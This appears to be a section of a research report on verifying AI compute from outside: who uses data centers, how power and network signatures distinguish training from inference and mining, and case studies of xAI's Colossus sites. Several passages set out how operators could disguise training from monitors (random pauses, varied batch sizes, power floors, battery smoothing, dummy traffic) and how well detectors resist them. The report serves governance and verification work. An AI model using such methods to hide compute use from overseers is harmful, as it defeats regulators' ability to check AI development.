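A project that names no customer may not have one yet. Developers had promoted the 4.5 GW Homer City gas plant in Pennsylvania for more than a year, announcing turbine orders and pipeline deals, but it had no customer for its power until Amazon made a deal. An analyst who assumed it already had a secret tenant would have overestimated how likely the plant was to be built.

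### Who rents the computers

Finding the owner may not reveal who uses the machines. At Abilene, a deed or building permit might lead to Crusoe, the developer. But the contract that lets OpenAI use Oracle's chips transfers no land and requires no construction, so it need not appear in any property or permit file. The user can also change without any visible work at the site.

Outsiders are getting better at finding sites, but they often don't know who uses them. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier, its estimate was 15%. In 2025, 404 Media quoted a statement on Epoch AI's website that the arrangement between an AI company and a data center's owner was "sometimes secret", which Epoch AI has since changed to "often secret".

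Outsiders depend mostly on announcements, leaks and financial disclosures to identify who uses a data center. These sources may include a customer's total spending but not which buildings it uses. The type of chip doesn't reliably identify the user, because Amazon can rent its Trainium chips to others and many companies use Nvidia's.

Even if the user's name is public, the share of the site it uses may not be. A customer with a tenth of Abilene's estimated capacity would have about 102,000 H100e, enough for a training run far above the European threshold. As the model's developer, that customer would have to notify the European Commission, though its name might not appear in any of the site's property records.

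## Telling training from inference and crypto mining by power use

Even when outsiders know who uses a data center, they may not know what its computers are doing. Its power use over time can help them find out, because training, inference and bitcoin mining draw power in different patterns. But the clearest differences last about a second, and few people outside a site can measure its power often enough to see them.

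### How each workload draws power

Pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, divides each batch of text among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its share of the text. The chips then combine their results over the network, update the parameters and begin the next batch.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while communicating. Because the chips work in step, the power draw of the whole job rises and falls with them. In the paper's measurements from racks of H100 servers during a large production run, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second.

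These swings can be large. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, the chips alone draw up to 70 MW. If their draw fell by 30% in each communication phase, the site's demand would drop by 21 MW and recover about once a second.

Chips exceed their rated power for around 50 milliseconds at a time, though the power supplies in the racks usually keep these spikes from reaching the rest of the site. On a scale of minutes, a training job's power dips when it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets it restart after a failure. One broken chip can halt the whole job, and power then stays low until the job restarts.

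Inference draws power less regularly than training. *From Servers to Sites*, a paper on modeling inference power, describes chips moving between prefill (processing a user's prompt, at high power), decode (writing the answer, at lower power) and idling. Servers handle different requests, so their peaks rarely coincide. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) cite a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the rated power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%, even though single servers had high peaks.

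Bitcoin mining has the simplest power pattern. Each machine repeats the same kind of calculation without waiting for the others, so a mine's power use is nearly flat until its owner switches machines off. Conventional cloud computing mixes many unrelated jobs, such as websites and databases, and its total load usually changes slowly.

| Workload | Milliseconds to seconds | Minutes | Days | Months |
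|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large swings in step | Dips for checkpoints, deep drops at failures | Nearly constant | High until the run ends |
| Inference | Irregular, mostly canceling between servers | Follows bursts of requests | Follows users' waking hours | Follows growth in use |
| Bitcoin mining | Flat | Flat unless switched off | Drops when power is expensive | Depends on bitcoin and power prices |
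| Conventional cloud | Small and irregular | Fairly steady | Mild daily cycle | Gradual change |

The daily and monthly patterns are the least reliable. An operator can fill the quiet hours of an inference site with training or other non-urgent work, which would flatten the daily cycle. A site that trains one model after another may show no clear end to any run.

### Why reinforcement learning resembles inference

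In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it after pretraining to improve a language model's reasoning and other skills. Generating the attempts is the same operation as answering users, and it can take up much of the run, as choosing moves did for AlphaGo Zero.

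Chips that are generating answers are unlikely to stay synchronized, because some answers are much longer than others. If an operator uses most of the chips to generate answers and the rest to update the model, the site's power use should look mostly like inference, with a smaller synchronized part. If all the chips alternate between the two tasks, power use might instead follow a slow cycle lasting minutes.

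*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge. Power use that looks like inference is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't training a model.

### Experiments on single chips and servers

Researchers have mostly tested workload classification with measurements from inside the data center. An early public test challenged participants to identify jobs on a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released data from 3,430 jobs covering 26 kinds of neural network. The data came from counters on the chips that measure power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities.

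The best of their first methods identified the network from 60 seconds of data about 93% of the time. The same family of methods was 10 percentage points less accurate on data from the start of a job, probably because loading data looks similar for every network. The challenge showed that different AI jobs leave different traces, but it did not test whether anyone could tell training from inference, because all of the jobs were training runs.

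Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine on-chip counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of runs as training or not training. It identified 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

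They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% when tested on a family that was not in its training data, but fell to about 43% for the hardest disguise. An outsider could not use this method without help, because the operator's software reads the counters and could report false values.

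A probe on the power cable avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. The most recognizable part of training was the parameter update, which is limited by memory speed and draws noticeably less power.

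Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of recordings. The fourth mixed inference with occasional low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added parameters. The classifier detected 48% to 88% of those recordings, or at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

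This experiment needed a sensor inside the server, and it tested only one chip, so it couldn't show how power use changes when chips wait for each other. The results are therefore little evidence of what a meter measuring thousands of chips at once would record. The published power profiles from the National Laboratory of the Rockies also lack direct measurements of a whole facility. Vercellino and colleagues measured training and inference on H100 servers ten times a second, then used a model to scale the results up to a facility.

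However, server measurements can improve size estimates. *Single-Node Power Demand During AI Training* reports that a server with eight H100s peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18% below its rated 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the servers for 100,000 H100s would peak at 105 MW, compared with 130 MW in the earlier table.

### Detecting training from a facility's meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked what a power meter on a whole facility could detect. They had no readings from such a meter, so they simulated them. In their simulation, one main job uses 90% of the computing power and is either training or inference. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs (short runs that adapt an existing model) share the rest.

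A training job in the simulation repeats its cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. In a real run the pace drifts, because every chip must wait for the slowest one, and overheating or a congested network can slow a run by tens of percent for hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught only 23% of training jobs when the pace drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

Their detector follows the drift instead. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame, compared with the frame's median. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

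score = (total contrast along the path − total size of frequency jumps) / number of frames

Contrast is the natural logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the median, and the detector counts jumps in steps of one-sixteenth of a hertz. Synchronized training produces one strong frequency that moves slowly, so a path can follow it with few jumps. Inference spreads its variation over many frequencies, so a path that follows the strongest one jumps constantly.

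The detector caught at least 96% of training recordings at every amount of drift, with the alarm level set so that 1% of inference recordings triggered it. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Meters that filter out fast variation before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

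The researchers also simulated eight ways to hide the cycle. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24% of recordings and more than doubled training time. Varying the amount of work in each step hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings without slowing the chips. But it made learning less efficient, and a small language model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Over a full day of monitoring, the detector still identified 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

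These results are promising for a simple meter, but they depend on the simulation. Its training model uses published figures, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real traces. Some inference is also periodic. A site processing a large batch of stored documents may repeat the same steps on many chips at once, and the detector would respond to that rhythm regardless of its cause.

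Earlier reports were more cautious. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that classifying work from signals such as power was "likely difficult" if a government was trying to hide the work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggested using power meters to check whether an operator's declared jobs add up to the site's total computation, but said that technical problems remained. The new simulation gives less reason for pessimism, though a test on a real facility would be much stronger evidence.

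### What mixed jobs and smoothing remove

Swings add up only if they happen together. For N identical machines whose power varies by an amount a,

synchronized swing = N × a

independent swing ≈ √N × a

If the power draw of 10,000 servers varies by 1 kilowatt each, the total varies by 10 megawatts when they vary in step but by only about 100 kilowatts when they vary independently. This is why the power draw of inference and cloud computing looks smoother at a facility's meter than at a single server.

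The power swings of separate training jobs also partly cancel out. Colossus 2 has enough computing capacity for 67 jobs the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each ran at its own pace, their combined swing would be about 8 times that of one job, or an eighth of the swing from a single job using the whole site. A fast enough recording would still contain a faint signal at each job's own frequency.

Operators have their own reasons to reduce the swings. Power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can damage equipment. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site's power changes and how much it varies at certain frequencies. A site may hide its training rhythm just by meeting these limits.

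One solution is to make chips waste power while they wait. Choukse and colleagues describe software that runs meaningless calculations during the quiet phases, which slows training by less than 5%. NVIDIA's GB200 can also hold a chip's power above a set floor. In a simulation based on the H100 measurements, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

This leaves some variation in power. The floor cannot exceed 90% of the rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so a job that draws 100 MW could vary by about 20 MW. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, raising the power of the quiet phases did not defeat the detector.

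It is unclear how widely operators will use the GB200 feature. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, which describes a software method the company tested on real training jobs, says such built-in features last only one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, consider the expected lifetime reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years.

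Batteries and other energy storage can hide the rhythm more completely by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while the chips calculate. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) has modeled a battery that keeps a site's draw from the grid constant while the AI load varies. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage that flattens the load completely, but they acknowledge that a meter on the grid side could not detect the rhythm in that case. A meter between the storage and the chips still could.

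Doing this requires little energy storage. In the 100,000-chip example, with a 21 MW swing once a second and equal time in each phase, the storage has to absorb and return only about 5 megajoules (1.5 kilowatt-hours) per cycle. That is a small fraction of an electric car's battery capacity, but the equipment would need to handle around 10 MW and survive tens of millions of cycles a year.

Hiding a failure takes far more energy. If a job drawing 148 MW stopped for ten minutes, the site could have to absorb up to 25 megawatt-hours to keep its draw from the grid unchanged. Smoothing should therefore remove the one-second rhythm more easily than the longer interruptions. But those interruptions are also less distinctive, because maintenance or a network fault can halt other kinds of work too.

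### Who has detailed measurements

The people best placed to see the training rhythm are those who already know what the site is doing.

| Observer | Usual data | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Chip and rack readings, from milliseconds to seconds | Individual training steps, checkpoints and failures |
| Utility | Totals every 5 to 15 minutes, sometimes with faster recorders | Long interruptions, daily cycles and shutdowns at high prices |
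| Grid operator | Readings of large sites every few seconds | Sudden stops and starts, but rarely single training steps |
| Researcher or reporter | Hourly totals for a region, monthly or annual sales | Little about one site's workload |

Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned and actual power use every 5 to 15 minutes. Averaging over 15 minutes would shrink a regular 21 MW swing to about 10 kilowatts at most, far too small to notice at a site that draws more than 100 MW. A utility that limits rapid swings needs a faster instrument to enforce the limit, so some utilities can probably record the swings that training causes, but they have little reason to share those records with outsiders.

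Monthly electricity totals, like annual water totals, cannot show when a site was busy. Even high average power use relative to the site's capacity would fit pretraining, bitcoin mining or a busy inference service.

An outsider might be able to detect large power swings without access to the meter, because the swings can make the voltage flicker for other customers on the same grid. In principle, a fast voltage recorder near the site could pick up a regular one-second rhythm. But other equipment could interfere, and utilities are most likely to press the sites with the largest swings to smooth their power use.

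### False alarms when training is rare

An accurate classifier can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 sites, of which 50 (5%) do large-scale training. Its classifier flags 90% of the sites that train (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (90% specificity).

The classifier flags 45 of the 50 training sites. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 alarms, only 45 are right, or about a third. In general,

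share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the share of sites that train.

The classifier is much better at clearing sites. Of the 860 it clears, only five are doing large-scale training, so a cleared site has about a 0.6% chance of doing so. This assumes that no operators disguise their training. If some do, the classifier will miss more training sites and that chance will be higher.

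At the detection and false-alarm rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, 63% of alarms would be correct if 5% of sites were training models, but only 25% if 1% were. Training was the most common workload in their test, so the classifier's overall accuracy there is a poor guide to how it would perform where training is rare.

Frequent checks create more false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute recording, a site that only did inference would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many recordings before raising an alarm. If 5% of sites were training, about 98% of alarms would be correct at the detection and false-alarm rates they report for a full day, even with the most effective disguise.

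Detection may be less accurate at real sites because the calculation treats errors as random. A site that regularly runs periodic batch inference could trigger the same false alarm every day. A regulator would learn more by checking an alarm against another kind of evidence, such as network traffic or an inspection, than by repeating the measurement.

### Bitcoin mines in Texas

A bitcoin mine in Texas can be easy to recognize because its owner has a strong reason to switch it off when power is expensive. Suppose a mine earns $80 of bitcoin for each megawatt-hour it uses. When the price of power rises above $80, a miner who pays the market price loses money by running the mine, and one with a cheaper fixed-price contract may earn more by selling the power back. Texas has also traditionally based part of large customers' transmission charges on their demand during the grid's summer peaks,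 which gives miners another reason to shut down for a few hours.

Stopping a bitcoin mine costs little beyond the lost bitcoin, because no long calculation is interrupted. AI chips are much more expensive to leave idle. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networks for a gigawatt of IT power cost $26 billion, which is about $590 per megawatt-hour over five years of constant use. An AI operator would save little by shutting down when electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour, but might stop if the price reached thousands of dollars.

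A utility could therefore compare a site's 15-minute readings with public market prices. A load that stays flat for days, falls almost to zero whenever prices spike, and returns soon afterward is probably a crypto mine. This test doesn't depend on the one-second rhythm, so smoothing wouldn't affect it.

Someone without meter data could try the same comparison with thermal images. Two images like SatVu's picture of the Rockdale mine, one taken when electricity is cheap and one when it is expensive, could show whether a site responds to prices. A drone would suit this better than HotSat-2 because Texas prices often peak in the early evening, and the satellite passes around noon and midnight.

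The price test can also mislead. An AI site with its own gas turbines may switch to them when grid power is expensive, so its grid meter would show a drop while every chip kept running. Warm chillers or turbine exhaust could show that the site was still operating. An AI operator may also have agreed to reduce its load during emergencies in return for an earlier grid connection.

### Converted mines

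Former crypto mines are harder to classify because, during a conversion, a site may have mining machines in some buildings and AI servers in others, all behind one meter. Mines already have land, substations and large grid connections, so some mining companies now also host AI computers. One is Core Scientific, which owns the Muskogee hall that SynMax found running earlier than reported.

Price spikes can help separate mining from AI load. If a 400 MW site falls to 150 MW each time power becomes expensive, about 250 MW is probably mining. The remaining 150 MW is an upper estimate of the AI load, since it may also include cooling and miners whose contracts give them no reason to stop. If the remainder grows over several months, the owner is probably replacing miners with other computers.

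The power data would not show whether those computers were training or serving users unless it included readings at least twice a second. Crypto mines usually have no backup generators because they can tolerate power cuts, so new generators and chillers beside a former mine suggest that a different kind of customer is moving in, though customers running either training or inference may want this equipment.

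## What network links and traffic reveal

Training and inference also use networks differently, so traffic might help distinguish them where power readings are inconclusive. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, but if they are all at one site, this traffic stays there. Outsiders can at best observe the traffic that enters or leaves a site and the cables that carry it.

### Traffic inside and outside a site

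Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the internal network of the company's Fairwater data centers connects chips at 800 gigabits per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips could send a combined 80 petabits (80 million gigabits) per second.

Far less data has to leave an inference site. If each of 100,000 chips generates 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at 4 bytes per token, the text amounts to 0.32 Gbps. If addresses, encryption and formatting multiply that by 50, the site sends 16 Gbps. Incoming prompts may be longer than the answers. Images and video need much more capacity.

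Training at a single site needs even less outside traffic. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which a 10 Gbps link can deliver in about 13 hours. The same link can send out a finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, in under half an hour. Between those transfers, the run may need little outside traffic for months.

| Activity | Traffic outside the site | Timing |
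|---|---|---|
| Inference | Many small exchanges with users | Follows users' waking hours |
| Pretraining at one site | A large delivery of data, then very little | Mostly quiet |
| Pretraining across sites | Similar amounts in both directions between a few sites | Steady for weeks or months |
| Reinforcement learning across sites | Model updates in one direction, generated text in the other | Repeats as the model changes |
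| Storage and backup | Large copies between a few sites, often one-way | Scheduled or irregular |

These patterns are only tendencies. A site that draws a lot of power but has little network traffic might be training a model, mining bitcoin or running a scientific simulation. A company may also mix backups, inference and training traffic on the same link.

### How much data training sends between sites

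In the simplest form of multi-site training, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites combine their gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change. The average flow in each direction between two sites is

flow = parameters × bits per parameter / seconds between exchanges

Gradients for a trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 16 terabits. Exchanging them every 20 seconds takes 800 Gbps each way. That is a large flow between cities, but no more than one chip's connection can carry inside Fairwater.

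If each site instead trains on its own for 500 steps before exchanging the accumulated changes, the exchanges happen once every 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, and the average data rate falls to 1.6 Gbps.

With more sites, the flow depends on how they combine their results. A common method passes data around a ring, which multiplies each site's flow by 2(N − 1)/N for N sites. The factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

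| Exchange | Two sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 800 Gbps | 1,400 Gbps |
| Every 24 steps, 16 bits | 33 Gbps | 58 Gbps |
| Every 24 steps, 4 bits | 8 Gbps | 15 Gbps |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 1.6 Gbps | 2.8 Gbps |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 0.4 Gbps | 0.7 Gbps |

These figures exclude protocol overhead and assume 20-second steps, with every site updating every parameter. They also assume that data can flow throughout the interval while the chips keep working. If the chips had to pause for each exchange, and the developer wanted it to take only 2 seconds, two sites would need an 8,000 Gbps link, even though the average flow would be far lower.

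Some estimates are much higher because they involve larger models and shorter pauses. Exchanging the gradients of a 100-trillion-parameter model in one second would require 1.6 petabits per second. Epoch AI has considered links of 4 to 20 petabits per second for the largest distributed runs possible by 2030. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across about a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

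### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is based on exchanging results only occasionally. Acker, Becker and colleagues report in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) that earlier work had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, with up to 500 times less communication. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) claims a reduction of up to 3,000 times compared with standard training. If that held for the trillion-parameter example, traffic between two sites would average about 0.27 Gbps.

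Google extended the method in April 2026 with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). It divides a model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at every step, so each piece is exchanged once every 24 steps. A central program merges the results without waiting for slow or broken groups of chips.

The researchers simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with one-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, standard training needed 198 Gbps and the new method with 4-bit exchanges needed 0.84 Gbps. The formula above, with its factor for eight sites, gives 140 and 1.5 Gbps. Both are within a factor of two of the simulated results, which is close enough to estimate what kind of link a run would need.

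Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model in eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run used 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing internet connections between data centers can largely provide. The run was about as fast as the same method with all the chips in one data center. Standard training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the paper acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it.

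The evidence on model quality comes from fairly small models. At 9 billion parameters, Google's method averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for standard training. Google's researchers note that Acker and colleagues' own version of DiLoCo did worse than standard training. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 80 times larger than the one Google trained across regions, so the last four rows of the table are untested estimates of what such a run might need.

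Developers can also use fast links to train larger models across sites. AIgazine, a secondary source, reports that Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear.

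Low-communication training makes traffic volume a much weaker clue. With Google's settings, a trillion-parameter run at eight sites would need about 15 Gbps per site, nearly the same as the inference example. Sending one piece of the model at each step also avoids the bursts an observer might notice if the sites exchanged the whole model every few hours. A steady flow of 800 Gbps in both directions would still be good evidence that two sites were working together, but a small flow wouldn't rule that out.

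*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train models over the internet. Community training is harder because home connections are slow. Epoch AI gives a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, so sending one set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model would take three days. Epoch AI finds that community training is growing about twentyfold a year but considers it unlikely to reach frontier amounts of computing this decade.

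### Fiber routes and contracts

A new fiber route leaves traces. Crews usually need permits to dig beside roads or cross railways and rivers, and long routes need small buildings with amplifiers roughly every 80 kilometers. Carriers also publish route maps to attract customers. Together, these traces can show that a cable reaches a site, but a company that leases strands in an existing cable can leave little evidence.

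Even a complete map would not show how much data the cable carries. Capacity depends on the equipment at the ends, and one pair of strands can carry tens of terabits per second. The 0.8 terabits per second in the example would fit easily on one pair, so almost any large data center could have enough fiber for multi-site training.

Company statements are more informative. Microsoft says it has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes this network as separate from general cloud traffic. GeekWire puts the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites roughly 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager says the network lets several sites support one training job, and the company says it spread the work out because land and power were limited.

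Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, but the first Wisconsin building did not start operating until April 2026. The announcement was evidence of a plan, not of a training run already using both sites. Microsoft also wants to move reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other work between sites, so heavy traffic on the link could have several causes.

The length of the network is harder to interpret. Microsoft says it added over 120,000 "fiber miles" in a year, some newly built and others repurposed from cables it already owned. The industry usually counts each strand separately, so one 144-strand cable between Wisconsin and Atlanta would account for about 100,000 fiber miles. Outsiders can't tell from the total how many routes there are or where they go.

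Carrier contracts can show the scale of a company's plans. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Carriers may report such deals to investors, but usually as totals that don't identify the sites being connected.

Analysts can use building locations and fiber links to identify likely groups of data centers. SemiAnalysis mapped Google sites in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion, about 15 miles from each other, and another about 50 miles away, and reported that Google was upgrading its sites in the region with high-bandwidth fiber. Under Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb, these sites would count as separate, but the links could let Google train one model across them. An outsider who estimated the largest possible training run from the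 Omaha buildings alone might therefore set the limit too low.

### Address and routing records

Public internet records describe networks better than they describe buildings. Regional registries list the organizations that hold blocks of internet addresses, and public monitoring projects record the routes that networks announce to each other. A newly announced block could reveal that a small company has opened a data center. But a large cloud company can use its existing addresses at a new site, so these records may not change when it opens one.

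An analyst can also measure how quickly a server replies. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so a server with a 2-millisecond round trip must be within 200 kilometers of the sender. This can rule out a claimed location, but it can't identify a building. Companies also often answer users through nearby servers that pass the requests to AI chips elsewhere.

These methods are least useful for detecting training runs split across sites. A private link between two data centers doesn't have to appear in public routing records, and its equipment doesn't have to respond to probes from outsiders.

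### What carriers and intelligence services can measure

A carrier that runs the equipment on a link can measure how much data passes and when, even if the customer encrypts it. It could notice that two sites exchanged equal amounts at a steady rate for three months, or that traffic from another site rose each morning and fell each night. But if the customer leases "dark" fiber, the carrier supplies only the fiber and the customer installs its own equipment, so the carrier knows the route but normally has no traffic counts.

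An intelligence service might tap the cable or break into the network equipment. Encryption would hide the content of messages but could leave their size and timing visible. An operator can hide these by encrypting the whole link and filling unused capacity with dummy data, so that an observer would see the same full link whether or not training was under way. This costs little on a link the operator already controls.

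Baker and colleagues include signals intelligence among the ways states could check compliance with an AI agreement, but say its effectiveness is unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that only two listed cyber or signals intelligence as a way to find undeclared computing. Five included limits on bandwidth or delay at monitored sites.

Such limits require access to the site but no interpretation of the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of 128 chips fast connections to each other and an outside connection just large enough for inference. At the rates in the earlier inference example, the group would need about 20 megabits per second. Sending one set of 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter model would then take nine days, which would make joint training with other groups impractical. For a 10-billion-parameter model, it would take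 only 2.2 hours, less than the 2.8 hours between exchanges in the 500-step example. A limit that blocks the largest runs might therefore still allow smaller ones.

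## Open-source investigations from 2024 to 2026

Outsiders rarely have traffic counts or fast power readings, so most investigations combine photographs, permits, utility announcements and company statements. The best-documented case is the Colossus complex on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. A utility, residents, lawyers, reporters and satellite analysts have published evidence about the complex, and some of their estimates can be checked against later disclosures.

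### Colossus 1

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work on the first site to April 24, 2024, when a road appeared at a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The local chamber of commerce did not announce the project until June 5, and it gave few details. Because xAI had not asked for tax incentives, it did not need approval from elected officials, and there was no tax agreement for outsiders to read. ProPublica reports that some of those officials learned of the project from the news.

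In July 2024 the utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published the first clue to the power supply of xAI's Memphis data center, a labeled image showing an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. Published dates for the first 100,000 H100s range from July to September, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had 139 MW of IT power by September 2. If the 8 MW label was right, xAI must have been generating most of its own power.

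The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that represents local opponents, says in its chronology *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* that residents had already noticed gas turbines at the site. On August 1 the group asked the county health department for the turbines' permits, and the department found none. This suggested that xAI was running the turbines without permission, but it also meant that no permit file listed their number or size. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

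On March 31, 2025, a plane from the aviation group SouthWings photographed the site for the law center. The group's April announcement, *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, reported that the pictures showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. Memphis mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were on and that xAI was storing the others. The law center then published thermal images from a second flight, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, apparently a repost of a news story. A few of the hot turbines might have shut down shortly before the flight, but that could hardly explain the 18 beyond the mayor's count.

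The mayor's figure also fits poorly with the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates from Musk's statements that the site had 200,000 chips and 278 MW of IT power by February 2025. Fifteen turbines of 16.5 MW, the model in the later permit, plus 8 MW from the grid would supply about 256 MW, which is less than the IT power even before cooling. That supply would have been enough only if the site was running well below capacity.

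Air pollution was a third, much weaker kind of evidence. *Time* magazine cited a study of NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. Traffic, weather and other industry could easily cause a change that small.

The new substation began supplying power on May 1, 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). It had already looked almost connected in satellite images from March 6, about eight weeks earlier. The chamber said the site now received 150 MW from the grid and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until another substation opened in the fall.

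Photographs can confirm that xAI removed turbines but not why, and accounts of the reason differ. The Southern Environmental Law Center says the company removed the unpermitted ones after receiving notice of a lawsuit in June, while the Federation of American Scientists credits public complaints. But the Greater Memphis Chamber had already announced removals in early May and linked them to the grid connection.

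In July 2025 the county approved the permit for 15 turbines. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists later counted 12 in a satellite image from October 19. She concluded that xAI was keeping to its permit, although the count does not measure the turbines' emissions. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* also counts 12, in an image from May 2026.

The federation's account of the earlier period is less reliable. The federation says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which would put 20 of the 35 over the limit. The January 2025 application and the county's reply to the records request make it much more likely that none of the 35 had a permit.

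### How the Colossus 1 estimate changed

In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its figure for the site's IT power from 340 MW to 268 MW because xAI had removed some chillers and its new cooling towers were not ready, though all the chips may still have been there.

Epoch AI's timeline returns the figure to 340 MW on November 7, a date based on the plan to connect the last substation in the fall. Images show unfinished work on October 19 and connected cables on February 11, 2026, so the increase may have come up to three months later.

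In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. It gave the capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's estimates of 340 MW and 230,000. Epoch AI had taken the chip numbers from Musk, so the comparison was not a blind test. An image from June 15 showed no major changes since February, even though the entire site had been due to change users in between.

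### Colossus 2 and the Southaven turbines

In March 2025 the chamber announced a second data center, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, without saying how xAI would power it. In May the utility said it was studying a supply of 260 MW to 1.1 GW but had not received a final request. The same month, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) warned that xAI appeared to be preparing a "truly staggering" number of turbines for the site. In July MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate, bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

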